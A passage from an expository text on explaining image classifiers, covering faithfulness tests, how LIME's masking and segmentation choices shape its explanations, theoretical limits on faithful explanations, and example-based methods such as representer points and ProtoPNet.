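Agreement can be perfect even when R² is below 1. If outputs above 0.5 count as "cyclist", the linear surrogate in the table above gives the right label in all four cases. Agreement can also be high simply because one label is much more common. If a model labels 95 of 100 patients healthy, a surrogate that labels everyone healthy agrees with it 95% of the time. Reporting agreement separately for each label reveals this, since the surrogate would score 100% on "healthy" and 0% on "ill".

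Some explanations only rank pixels or regions by importance and so have no output to compare with the model's. *RISE* (2018) proposed *deletion* and *insertion* tests for these. The deletion test blackens pixels a few at a time, from most to least important, and records the probability of the original label after each step. The score is the area under the curve of probability against the share of pixels removed. A good ranking makes the probability fall early, so a low score is better. The insertion test restores pixels in the same order, often starting from a blurred copy of the image, and a high score is better.

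For example, suppose an image has four regions of equal size. Deleting them in a good order might give probabilities of 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, and an area under the curve of about 0.24. The reverse order might give 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0, and an area of about 0.69. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets a score of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross as meaning that about 27% of the pixels must be deleted before the classifier no longer recognises the bird. This interpretation is exact only if the probability stays at 1 until that point and then drops straight to 0. The test also uses only the order of the regions, not how much importance each received, so importances of 10, 2, 1 and 0 score the same as 4, 3, 2 and 1.

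*Infidelity* does take the amounts into account. It changes the input at random many times. For each change, it adds up the effects the explanation predicts and squares the difference between that sum and the actual change in output. It then averages these squared differences, which makes it close to the surrogate error derived above. *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations* (2025) applies a similar comparison to explanations that use named concepts.

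### Why the measures disagree

Suppose a classifier outputs "bicycle" if either wheel is visible, and an explanation names only the front wheel. *Sufficiency* tests whether the named region is enough by itself. The explanation passes, because the classifier still outputs "bicycle" when everything else is hidden. *Comprehensiveness* tests how far the output falls when the named region is removed. The explanation fails completely, because the back wheel is still visible and the output doesn't fall. For the cyclist detector, by contrast, an explanation that names only the person passes comprehensiveness, because the output drops to 0 without the person, but fails sufficiency, because a person alone isn't a cyclist.

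Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that any two of infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can disagree about which of two explanations is more faithful. They break eight measures down into which inputs to compare, what counts as a good result on each, and how to combine the results. In their view, the measures disagree mainly because an explanation like "the front wheel" is ambiguous. It could mean that the prediction depends on the wheel or that the wheel alone is enough to produce it.

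Shanklin and colleagues therefore recommend choosing a measure by what the explanation is for. Their example is the letter US lenders must send when they refuse credit, which has to give the "principal reasons". Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed finding these reasons by comparing the applicant with an approved reference applicant. They replace groups of related variables with the reference applicant's values and calculate how much each group contributes to the difference in score. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that the legal setting supports some choices in this procedure and leaves others open.

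### Unrealistic inputs

Many of these tests run the model on altered inputs, and a photograph with black patches is unlike the usual training data. If the probability of "dog" falls when a region turns black, the region may have been important, or the model may respond erratically to black patches. The same problem affects the surrogates, because researchers fit many of them to the model's outputs on the same kind of images.

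*How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) reviews several attempts to solve the problem. ROAR removes the supposedly important pixels from the training images too and trains a new model on them, so that masked images are no longer unfamiliar. But the new model may rely on different parts of the image from the original one, so the test shows whether the pixels contain useful information more than whether the original model used it. ROAD avoids retraining by filling the gaps with estimated pixels. Work on ROAD also showed that the shape of a mask can give away the label, as when cutting out all the pixels of a bird leaves a bird-shaped hole.

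In a study of text, *ICE* (2026) found that faithfulness scores could differ by as much as 44 percentage points depending on whether words were deleted or replaced with other words. In 18 of 56 English test configurations that used deletion, the words that explanations picked out scored worse than randomly chosen words. Replacement keeps the text more natural, but the new words may carry some of the same information as the old ones, which would make an explanation look less faithful than it is. A faithfulness score therefore means little unless researchers also report how they altered the inputs and how random choices scored.

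### Complexity, fidelity and coverage

A linear surrogate that can't match a model everywhere may still match it in a small region. Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, call the size of this region *coverage* and study how it trades off against complexity and fidelity. A short stretch of a curved boundary between two classes is almost straight, so a simple surrogate fits it well. Reducing coverage can therefore allow higher fidelity at the same complexity, or a simpler surrogate at the same fidelity, but the explanation then applies to fewer inputs.

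One experiment used a neural network trained on two interlocking crescents of points. To explain the network's output at one point, the experimenters drew 2,000 random points from a circle around it, labelled them with the network and fitted a linear classifier. As they shrank the circle, the classifier agreed with the network more often, until further shrinking made little difference. The weight on one of the two variables also changed sign, from positive in the largest circle to negative in the smaller ones. A reader who saw only one of these signs would not know that the direction of the variable's effect depended on the radius.

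Poyiadzi and colleagues then repeated the fit 500 times at each radius with fresh samples of 200 points. As the radius grew, agreement generally fell and the results varied somewhat more from sample to sample. On a real diabetes dataset, smaller regions generally allowed higher agreement and tended to need fewer variables. Poyiadzi and colleagues recommend showing users a range of radii rather than one chosen in advance. Their experiments used few variables, though, and they expect high-dimensional data to need much larger samples.

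LIME makes the same trade by adding a penalty for complexity to a measure of error that gives nearby inputs more weight. How it draws its samples also matters. *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretablity* (2018) shows that variables with a large effect across the whole dataset can hide those that matter near the chosen input. This may be partly why Burger's surrogates scored so much lower near the point they were supposed to explain.

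Restricting the surrogate to a smaller region doesn't add a missing variable. Masking one sepia photograph already restricts the surrogate to sepia pictures, which is why its error is so low and why it can't show what distinguishes sepia pictures from others.

### Must explanations be wrong?

Rudin argues that explanations "must be wrong" because a perfectly faithful one would make the model unnecessary. This argument applies whatever the variables are.

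*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) proves this as a theorem about *Kolmogorov complexity*, the length of the shortest program that computes a given function. If an explanation has lower Kolmogorov complexity than the model, their outputs must differ on at least one input. If they agreed on every input, they would be the same function and have the same Kolmogorov complexity.

The theorem guarantees only one disagreement, which could be on an image of random noise that no camera would take. It also depends on what a network computes, not on its size, so a network with millions of weights could behave like the gull classifier described earlier, which "water present" explained perfectly on the test photographs. Rudin would reply that nobody needs the network in that case.

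Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, add the model's performance to the argument. A complete description of a model can help to compress data, because outputs that the model considers likely need only short codes. If $Q(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the model gives to output $y$ on input $x$, and $C(y \mid x)$ is the length of the shortest program that produces $y$ from $x$, then, leaving out smaller terms,

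$$-\log_2 Q(y \mid x) + \text{length of the explanation} \geq C(y \mid x)$$

Suppose the correct answer to a question takes at least 10,000 bits to describe, and a good model gives it a probability of $2^{-2000}$. A completely faithful explanation of the model's behaviour on that question then needs about 8,000 bits, or around a thousand characters. Suzuki and Wang conclude that researchers should give up complete faithfulness for complex tasks and explain only the parts that matter for a given use.

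However, their result barely constrains explanations of image classifiers. Naming one of 1,000 labels takes about 10 bits, so the right-hand side is tiny and the inequality allows very short explanations. The result matters mainly for models that produce long texts or images.

An explanation can also be completely faithful within a region of inputs. In *Models That Are Interpretable But Not Transparent*, Zhong, Chen and Rudin (2025) generate explanations that hold exactly for a set of inputs around the one in question while revealing as little as possible about the rest of the model. For instance, if a lender's model refuses everyone with an income below one level and debts above another, stating that rule fully explains those refusals without disclosing any other rule. But this works because the model is made of logical rules, and a neural network is not.

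### The comparison with idealised models in science

Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, accepts that surrogates work differently from the models they explain and sometimes give different outputs, but holds that they can still provide understanding. The ideal gas law falsely assumes that molecules do not interact, yet people who learn it understand gases better. Scientists use such *idealisations* because they are simple, show which details make no difference, and isolate one pattern among many. Fleisher argues that a LIME surrogate can do all of this for a neural network.

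The comparison is weakened because physicists know roughly when the gas law fails, for example at high pressure, whereas users of a surrogate often don't know where it stops matching the model. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) argues that approximate explanations can contribute to scientific knowledge, provided that researchers acknowledge the explanations' limits and test the hypotheses that come out of them.

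Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, takes a position between Rudin and Fleisher, agreeing that falsehood alone is no objection but holding that a good idealisation of this type may distort only what makes no difference to the result. A Dutch model of nitrogen pollution broke this rule. To save computing time, its modellers assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 kilometres, while nitrogen from farms could travel much further. This shifted the blame from motorways to farms, and the modellers later removed the assumption. Sullivan finds that leading methods for scoring the importance of variables often fail in the same way, and cites tests in which the best of them agreed with the underlying model only about 85% of the time.

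By this standard, the surrogate for the sepia photograph fails despite its tiny error, because it leaves out the only thing that affects the detector's output.

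## Image regions in place of pixels

The simplest way to turn pixels into something people recognise is to group them into regions called superpixels. In a photograph of a dog on a lawn, a viewer can see that one superpixel shows an ear and another a patch of grass. Ribeiro and colleagues' method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), uses these regions to explain a single prediction. It only has to run the classifier on altered copies of the photograph, so it works for any classifier.

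### How LIME works

1. A segmentation algorithm divides the photograph into $d$ superpixels.
2. The software draws a random mask $z$, a list of $d$ ones and zeros in which 1 leaves a region visible and 0 hides it. It repeats this many times, typically 1,000.
3. For each mask, it rebuilds the photograph with the hidden regions painted over and runs the classifier on the result.
4. It gives each masked photograph a closeness weight, which is higher the more the photograph resembles the original.
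5. It selects the $K$ regions that best predict the classifier's output.
6. It fits a linear model to the outputs using only those regions, and counts errors on close photographs more heavily.

The weights of this linear model are the explanation. Software usually displays them by highlighting the regions with the largest positive weights.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the procedure as an optimisation problem. For a photograph $x$, the explanation is the surrogate

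$$\xi(x) = \underset{g \in G}{\arg\min}\ \left[\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)\right]$$

where $f$ is the classifier's probability for one label, $G$ is the set of linear models, $\mathcal{L}$ is the surrogate's error near $x$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. If $x_z$ is the photograph with mask $z$ applied, the error is

$$\mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_z \pi_x(z)\,\left(f(x_z) - g(z)\right)^2, \qquad \pi_x(z) = \exp\left(-\frac{D(x, x_z)^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

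Here $D$ is the distance between the original and the masked photograph, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the closeness weight $\pi_x$ falls as that distance grows.

The penalty $\Omega$ is zero for a surrogate that uses at most $K$ regions and infinite for any other. Finding the best $K$ regions exactly would mean trying every possible set, and there are about 848 million ways to choose 10 regions out of 40. Ribeiro and colleagues instead approximate the best set by fitting a lasso model and keeping the $K$ regions it selects. They then fit the weights of those regions by least squares.

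The photographs that count as close can look very different from the original. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What does LIME really see in images?*, describe the software's default settings, under which closeness depends only on the share $t$ of regions that the mask hides:

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{(1 - \sqrt{1-t})^2}{2 \times 0.25^2}\right)$$

This gives 0.87 for a photograph with a quarter of its regions hidden, 0.50 with half hidden and 0.14 with three quarters hidden. But by default the software hides each region with a probability of one half. If a photograph has 60 regions, about 95% of the masks hide between 23 and 37 of them, so the surrogate is fitted almost entirely to pictures with roughly half their regions hidden. The original paper's method first draws the number of visible regions at random, which produces more pictures that are nearly intact.

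### A case with three regions

Suppose the photograph has only three regions, which show a dog's head ($z_1$), its body ($z_2$) and the lawn ($z_3$), and that the classifier's probability for "dog" is

$$f = 0.1 + 0.6\,z_1 + 0.2\,z_1 z_2$$

The body raises the probability only if the head is also visible, and the lawn has no effect. There are eight possible masks. If LIME uses each of them once, with equal closeness weights and no limit on the number of regions, the best weight for a region is the average output with the region visible minus the average output with it hidden:

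| Region | Average when visible | Average when hidden | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Body | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| Lawn | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 |

The constant that makes the averages match is 0.05, so the surrogate is

$$g = 0.05 + 0.7\,z_1 + 0.1\,z_2$$

For the whole photograph it predicts 0.85, while the classifier outputs 0.9. Its R² over the eight masks is 0.98. As with the cyclist detector, the remaining error is all misfit, here because the body matters only together with the head.

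Hiding only the body lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.7, a drop of 0.2, yet the body's weight is 0.1. The weight is smaller because it is an average that includes the masks where the head is hidden too, and there the body makes no difference. If LIME used only the intact photograph and the three copies with one region hidden, the weights would be 0.8, 0.2 and 0, so the body's weight would double with the same classifier.

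### The original tests

Ribeiro and colleagues measured LIME's faithfulness on text. They trained two kinds of simple classifier, decision trees and sparse linear models, to tell positive from negative reviews of books and DVDs. Each classifier used at most ten words per review, so the researchers knew which words a correct explanation should contain. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of them for both kinds of classifier and both sets of reviews.

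This result does not cover images. The text classifiers took the presence or absence of words as input, and the explanations used the same variables. Software can also delete a word from a review without replacing it. An image classifier takes pixels as input, which the regions only summarise, and hiding a region means painting something over it.

For images, the paper offers examples and a small user study. In one example, Google's Inception network gives a picture of a dog playing an acoustic guitar a 32% probability of "electric guitar" and 24% of "acoustic guitar". LIME highlights the fretboard, which both instruments have, so the mistake looks reasonable. But the highlighting shows only a location, and the viewer supplies the name "fretboard". The network may have responded to the strings, the colour of the wood or the angle of the neck.

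The user study used a classifier that the researchers had made bad on purpose. They trained it to distinguish wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further photographs it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers then showed 27 graduate students, who had all taken a course in machine learning, ten of its predictions. Eight were correct. The other two were a husky in snow and a wolf without it. The students answered questions about the classifier, saw the same photographs again with LIME's explanations, and answered once more:

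| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the bad classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The explanations probably caused most of this change, but there was no comparison group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations. The task was also easy for region-based explanations, since snow fills large, connected areas that anyone can name.

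### What the weights converge to

LIME draws its masks at random, so two runs on the same photograph can give different weights. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the weights converge as the number of masks grows, and derived a formula for their limits. Their analysis omits the selection of $K$ regions, which the default software also skips. Their proof requires an impractical number of masks, which grows with the seventh power of the number of regions and, at the default closeness setting, includes a factor of about $6 \times 10^{27}$. But this is an upper limit on how many are needed, and in their experiments with simple functions, 1,000 masks gave weights close to the predicted values.

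The formula is complicated in general but simple if all masks count equally:

$$\beta_j = 2\left(\mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f]\right)$$

Here $\beta_j$ is the weight of region $j$, and the averages are over random masks. Because each region is visible half the time, $\beta_j$ equals the average output with the region visible minus the average output with it hidden. The three weights in the dog example were calculated this way.

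Garreau and Mardaoui used their results to check LIME on classifiers so simple that the right explanation is obvious. One was a shape detector for greyscale images, which outputs 1 if every pixel in a certain shape is bright enough and 0 otherwise. If the shape lies inside a single region and LIME hides regions by turning them black, it correctly gives that region a weight of 1 and all the others 0.

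If the shape extends over $p$ regions and all masks are weighted equally, each region gets a weight of $1/2^{p-1}$, and the total importance shrinks. For four regions, each weight is 0.125, although hiding any one of them switches the detector off. The surrogate then predicts 0.31 for the intact image, where the detector outputs 1, and its R² is 0.27. A segmentation that cuts an object into pieces can therefore make the object look unimportant, even when the classifier depends on nothing else.

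The other simple case was a linear classifier with a weight $\lambda_u$ on each pixel $u$. LIME's weight for a region is then

$$\beta_j = \sum_{u \in \text{region } j} \lambda_u\,(\text{pixel}_u - \text{fill}_u)$$

where $\text{fill}_u$ is the value that replaces the pixel when the region is hidden. This formula holds whatever the closeness setting.

Neural networks are not linear, but a linear function can approximate them between the masked and the original photograph. Garreau and Mardaoui built this approximation from *gradients*, which measure how fast the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. They averaged each pixel's gradient along a straight path from the fully masked photograph to the original and used the average in place of $\lambda_u$. The formula then sums, over a region, the pixel scores given by *integrated gradients*, an established method for measuring the importance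 of single pixels.

To see how well this approximation predicts LIME's behaviour, they compared the five regions that each method ranked highest. Their measure divides the number of regions on both lists by the number on at least one list. It is 1 for identical lists and about 0.05 for a random choice from 60 regions. It averaged 0.99 for a small network with one hidden layer. For three large networks on realistic photographs, it was between 0.35 and 0.43, where 0.43 means that the lists shared three of their five regions. The weights that the two methods gave to regions differed considerably.

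The approximation is faster than LIME because it needs only about 20 gradient calculations, while LIME needs 1,000 runs of the classifier. But it requires access to the network's gradients, and it fails for models such as random forests, whose output changes in jumps and so has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Agreement between the two methods doesn't show that either is faithful, since both depend on the same fill colour.

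### The choice of masking colour

The toy classifier with four pixels shows how much this colour can matter. Let its last two pixels, which have brightnesses of 24 and 2 and weights for "cat" of 0.1 and 2.0, form one region. If hidden pixels turn black, this region gets a weight of

$$0.1 \times 24 + 2.0 \times 2 = 6.4$$

If they take on the region's average brightness, which is 13, it gets

$$0.1 \times (24 - 13) + 2.0 \times (2 - 13) = -20.9$$

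So the region's weight for "cat" is positive when the region is compared with black and negative when it is compared with grey. Both weights are correct, but a viewer who sees only the highlighted picture doesn't know which comparison produced it.

By default, LIME fills each hidden region with its own average colour. If a region is already a single colour, hiding it changes nothing, so it gets zero weight even if the classifier relies on it heavily. Average colours can also leave an object recognisable, as in the earlier Eskimo dog example. When Sokol and Flach hid all but one region of a husky photograph, the classifier's probability for "Eskimo dog" fell from 83% to only 77% with average colours, but to 9% with black. The longer *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* repeats the test with 11 regions, and the probability falls from 84% to 78% with average colours and to 15% with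 black. Filling each region with a different random colour gives 56%, because the outlines between the patches still show the dog's shape.

The same paper tests 11 ways of choosing the colour on a larger set of photographs, divided into between 5 and 40 regions. For each number of hidden regions, the experimenters drew 100 random masks and measured how much the probability of the original label changed. Black, white, red, green, blue and pink had about the same effect. Average colours removed clearly less information, and the difference grew with the number of regions, since smaller regions are more uniform. Sokol and Flach recommend against using average colours at all.

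They also use this result to question the husky and wolf study. If the software replaces snow with its average colour, the patch is still off-white, and the classifier may hardly react. This is a good reason to expect LIME to miss snow in other photographs. It is a weaker objection to the study itself, because people did find the snow from the explanations, and the researchers knew it was the right answer. Ribeiro and colleagues also describe hidden regions as greyed out, not filled with their average colour.

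Changing the fill colour does not always help. In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight rules for choosing the colour on a photograph that a network had labelled "band-aid". None of them led LIME to rank the plaster as the most important region. They then filled the hidden regions by *inpainting*, in which a second neural network generates a plausible continuation of the surroundings, and LIME ranked the plaster first. The first network's gradients suggest that the plaster influenced the prediction, but don't prove that it mattered most.

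Inpainted pictures can look much more like real photographs than pictures with flat patches of average colour. The usual measure, FID, compares a network's activations on two sets of images, and a lower score means the sets are more alike. Lindl and colleagues obtained 6.7 for their method and 30.5 for average colours. An older inpainting network scored 56.5, worse than the flat patches.

A good inpainting network may create its own problem by painting the hidden object back in. In one photograph, a mask covered three rose hips but left a thin rim of red around them, and the network used the rim to restore them. Extending the mask by eight pixels on every side solved this. Even so, the explanation now depends on what a second network has learned about plausible images, and few users will be able to check that.

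Masking can also push a classifier towards a particular label. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, describe a network that correctly detects a tumour in a brain scan. When they blacked out parts of the scan away from the tumour, the network's prediction changed to "healthy", although the tumour was still fully visible. Across many scans, masking systematically shifted predictions towards "healthy".

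LIME's weights include this *missingness bias*. Garreau and Mardaoui showed that LIME's explanation of a sum of two functions is the sum of their explanations. If blackening any region lowers the probability of "tumour" by 0.01, whatever the region shows, LIME adds 0.01 to the weight of every region, including those that show only healthy tissue.

Sridhar and colleagues correct the bias without retraining the network. They multiply its raw scores by a matrix and add a constant to each, which takes only six numbers for a classifier with two labels. They choose these numbers so that the corrected prediction for a masked scan matches the original prediction for the intact one. On brain scans, the regions LIME picked out from the corrected model better preserved its prediction on their own.

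However, the corrected model is no longer quite the one doctors would use. The training target is also questionable, because it stays at "tumour" even when the mask covers the tumour and the classifier should change its answer. A classifier that scores small patches separately avoids the problem without hiding anything, but using one means giving up the original model.

### How the segmentation changes the answer

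The result for shape detectors suggests that LIME's explanation depends on where the boundaries of the regions fall. In *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality*, Pihlgren and Främling (2024) compared this effect with the effect of the formula for calculating importance, which usually gets more attention. They combined five formulas, including those of LIME, SHAP and RISE, with different segmentations and ways of drawing masks, and tested the resulting variants, more than 300 in all, on three networks and 1,000 photographs. Each variant's score is the average probability when pixels are hidden from least to most important, minus the average when they are hidden in the reverse order. A higher score is better.

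Both segmentations had a target of 49 regions. One was a 7 by 7 grid, and the other used *SLIC*, an algorithm that groups pixels by colour and position around evenly spaced centres. Switching from the grid to SLIC raised LIME's average score from 15.0 to 17.4. With SLIC, the formulas of LIME, SHAP, RISE and a fourth method all scored between 17.1 and 18.0, so the choice of formula made little difference.

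The number of masks mattered even more. LIME scored 6.8 with 50 random masks, 24.1 with 400, and 25.8 with several thousand. The low first score is expected, because a surrogate for 49 regions has 50 unknowns, counting the constant. Fifty masks are barely enough to determine them, so the fit absorbs every accidental interaction between regions. RISE's simpler averages scored 16.0 with the same 50 masks.

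Segmentation has a larger effect on scanned documents, which look very different from the photographs that superpixel algorithms were designed for. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) trained a network to sort scans into 16 categories and used LIME to explain its predictions on invoices, budgets and forms. They compared the regions produced by SLIC and *quickshift* (LIME's default) with regions that suit a page better, including the boxes that text-recognition software draws around text and the cells of a simple grid.

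The table gives the averages for five of their nine segmentations. Stability measures how well the region rankings agree between repeated runs, with 1 for perfect agreement. Insertion (higher is better) and deletion (lower is better) are the tests from RISE.

| Regions | Stability | R² | Insertion | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quickshift | 0.432 | 0.389 | 0.080 | 0.073 |
| SLIC | 0.792 | 0.218 | 0.374 | 0.089 |
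| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 | 0.764 | 0.031 |
| 4 × 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 | 0.589 | 0.126 |
| Text boxes and a 30 × 10 grid | 0.615 | 0.285 | 0.266 | 0.090 |

Text boxes did best on three of the four measures in this table. Quickshift also had a good deletion score, but its insertion score casts doubt on that result. The probability collapsed soon after the first regions were blacked out, but during insertion it stayed near zero until almost the whole page was restored. This suggests that the network performs poorly on any page full of irregular black fragments, whichever regions they cover.

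Telnoff and colleagues attribute the advantage of text boxes partly to their meaning and partly to their number, since fewer regions mean fewer weights to estimate. The table suggests that the number accounts for much of the difference in stability. The 16 cells of a coarse grid have no particular meaning, yet they gave the most stable explanations. Adding a fine grid around the text boxes left the boxes intact but made the explanations less stable than SLIC's.

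The R² values are low throughout. Even with text boxes, the surrogate accounted for only a little over half of the variation in the network's output, and with SLIC about a fifth. Someone who reads the highlighted regions as the reasons for a prediction is relying on a surrogate that misses much of how the network responds to masked pages.

The choice of regions also affected whether LIME exposed a fault in the network. Many scans in this dataset carry identification codes that happen to differ between categories, and earlier studies had found that networks use them as a shortcut. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 documents by hand. In 15 of them, LIME with text boxes ranked the code as the most important region. With SLIC, the code was among the top five regions in only 5 of those 15. In the other 10, its average rank was about 39, because SLIC had merged the small code with the empty paper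 around it. An auditor who looked only at the highlighted superpixels would have missed the shortcut in most of these documents.

### Regions from a segmentation network

For ordinary photographs, *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) takes the regions from Segment Anything, a large neural network trained to outline objects. This network tends to outline an object as a whole, whereas superpixel algorithms often cut it into several pieces or merge part of it with the background.

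DSEG-LIME first cleans up the outlines, which can overlap and leave gaps. It discards regions of fewer than 500 pixels and arranges the rest in a tree, so that a car door becomes a branch of the car. It then keeps only the top level of the tree, assigns any leftover pixels to the nearest region, and runs ordinary LIME on the result. A user who wants more detail can split the most important regions into their parts and run LIME again.

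Knab and colleagues compared DSEG-LIME with four conventional algorithms on 100 photographs, and tuned the others to produce similar numbers of regions. Each explanation consisted of up to three highlighted regions. These are the results with LIME's standard formula:

| Test | DSEG | SLIC | Quickshift | Felzenszwalb | Watershed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction changes without the highlighted regions (of 100) | 72 | 39 | 33 | 43 | 44 |
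| Highlighted regions preserve the prediction by themselves (of 100) | 77 | 74 | 68 | 71 | 79 |
| Removing regions in order of importance (lower is better) | 1.12 | 0.81 | 1.57 | 1.49 | 0.79 |

DSEG-LIME did far better than the other methods on the first test, about as well as the best of them on the second and worse than two of them on the third. With three modified versions of LIME, it did best on the third test as well, scoring between 0.44 and 0.50. Its highlighted regions were slightly larger than the other methods', which may explain some of its lead on the first test, since removing more of a picture is more likely to change the prediction. It took nearly twice as long to run as LIME with SLIC. Knab and colleagues also found its advantage less clear for ResNet, a network that takes smaller images, and warn that it may do worse than conventional algorithms when recognising the relevant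 regions takes specialist knowledge.

In a study with 87 participants and 20 photographs, people preferred DSEG-LIME's explanations. They rated them 4.16 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.25 for the next best method, and DSEG-LIME came first in 60% of the comparisons. However, participants knew only the photograph and the predicted label, so they could judge whether an explanation looked sensible but not whether it was faithful. Segment Anything draws its outlines without information about the classifier. If a classifier recognises guitars by the fretboard alone, an explanation that neatly outlines the whole guitar will still look right to most people.

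## Example images and small patches in place of pixels

Superpixel variables record which regions of a photograph are visible. Another kind of variable measures how similar the photograph is to a stored one. A viewer comparing the two side by side may recognise what they share, such as the pattern on a wing, without having a word for it.

### A score as a sum of similarities

Suppose a network's last layer receives two activations and computes the score for "cat" as

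$$\text{score} = 1.0 \times a_1 - 0.5 \times a_2$$

Neither activation has a name. A new photograph has activations of 2 and 1, so its score is 1.5. The same score can come from comparing the photograph with three training photographs. The measure of similarity here is the *dot product*, which multiplies matching activations and adds up the results:

| Training photograph | Activations | Similarity | Weight | Contribution |
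|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat on a sofa | 3, 1 | 7 | 0.4 | 2.8 |
| Cat in a box | 1, 2 | 4 | 0.3 | 1.2 |
| Dog | 1, 3 | 5 | −0.5 | −2.5 |

The contributions add up to 1.5. The two calculations agree for every new photograph because multiplying the three rows of activations by these weights and adding them gives 1.0 and −0.5, which are the last layer's own weights.

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, prove that a trained network's scores take this form under one condition. Training must include a penalty $\lambda\lVert\Theta\rVert^2$ on the last layer's weights $\Theta$, and it must have reached a *stationary point*, where the gradient of the training objective is zero. Let $L_i$ be the loss on training image $i$, $\Phi_i$ the network's scores for it and $f_i$ its last-layer activations. For $n$ training images, the condition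 is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i \frac{\partial L_i}{\partial \Phi_i} f_i^T + 2\lambda\Theta = 0$$

Solving for $\Theta$ and multiplying by the activations $f_t$ of a new image gives

$$\Phi_t = \sum_i \alpha_i\, f_i^T f_t, \qquad \alpha_i = -\frac{1}{2\lambda n}\frac{\partial L_i}{\partial \Phi_i}$$

With the usual loss for classification, the weight of a training image for a given label is $(y - p)/(2\lambda n)$, where $y$ is 1 if the image carries the label and 0 if not, and $p$ is the probability the network gives that label. Similarity to a training image that carries the label raises the label's score, and similarity to any other training image lowers it. Images that the network classifies correctly with confidence have small weights, while mislabelled ones tend to have large weights. Yeh and colleagues flipped 40% of the labels in a set of car and horse pictures, then used the weights to look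 for the errors. By checking the images with the largest weights first, they found about as many wrong labels as with *influence functions*, an established but slower method.

The negative weights can also explain a mistake. One network labelled an antelope as a deer. The training images that most lowered its "antelope" score showed antelopes next to other animals but carried the other animal's label.

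For the many networks trained without the penalty, Yeh and colleagues refit each network's last layer with the penalty added, using its original outputs as targets instead of the true labels. The refit network is strictly a surrogate, but a very close one. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, its outputs had a correlation of almost 1 with the original network's, and refitting took less than a minute.

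The full sum has one term for each training image, or 50,000 for CIFAR-10. A person sees only a handful of these images, and their terms don't add up to the score. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) adds that the method depends only on the final layer's representation. If two photographs have similar activations because both show a blue sky, the explanation shows the pair, but the viewer has to guess why they match.

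### ProtoPNet

ProtoPNet builds the comparison into the model and applies it to parts of pictures. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), in *This Looks Like That*, a paper that Rudin co-wrote, trained it to recognise the 200 bird species in CUB, a standard set of photographs. It classifies a photograph in five steps:

1. An ordinary image network turns the photograph into a 7 by 7 grid and describes each of the 49 cells by a list of 128, 256 or 512 activations.
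2. The model compares every cell with every prototype, which is a list of the same length. Each species has ten prototypes, so there are 2,000.
3. It converts the squared distance $d^2$ between a cell and a prototype into a similarity score.
4. For each prototype, it keeps only the highest of the 49 scores.
5. A linear layer multiplies the 2,000 remaining scores by weights and adds them up for each species.

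The similarity score is

$$\text{similarity} = \log\frac{d^2 + 1}{d^2 + \epsilon}$$

where $\epsilon$ is a small number that keeps the result finite. If $\epsilon$ is 0.0001, a perfect match scores 9.2, a squared distance of 0.1 scores 2.4 and a squared distance of 1 scores 0.7. In one photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker, the head scored 6.499 against a head prototype of that species and the wing scored 4.392 against a wing prototype. With weights of 1, the two would contribute 10.891 points to the species' total.

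Training begins with the linear layer's weights fixed at 1 for a species' own prototypes and −0.5 for all others. The network learns to place at least one cell of each photograph close to a prototype of the right species and to keep all cells away from the prototypes of other species.

At this stage a prototype is only a list of numbers that may not correspond to any picture. The next step, *projection*, replaces it with the activations of the nearest cell from a real training photograph of the same species, so software can display that part of the photograph. Chen and colleagues prove that this replacement doesn't change a prediction that is clear enough, provided the prototypes don't move far. Finally, they retrain the linear layer with a penalty that pushes the negative weights towards zero, so the model relies mainly on what a bird resembles rather than on what it doesn't resemble.

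They compared ProtoPNet with plain versions of the same networks on cropped bird photographs:

| Base network | Plain | ProtoPNet |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 74.6% | 76.1% |
| VGG-19 | 75.1% | 78.0% |
| ResNet-34 | 82.3% | 79.2% |
| ResNet-152 | 81.5% | 78.0% |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.5% | 80.2% |
| DenseNet-161 | 82.2% | 80.1% |

The largest drop in accuracy was 3.5 percentage points, and both VGG networks improved. Summing the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8%, but it tripled the number of prototypes, and combining plain networks usually raises their accuracy too.

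### BagNets

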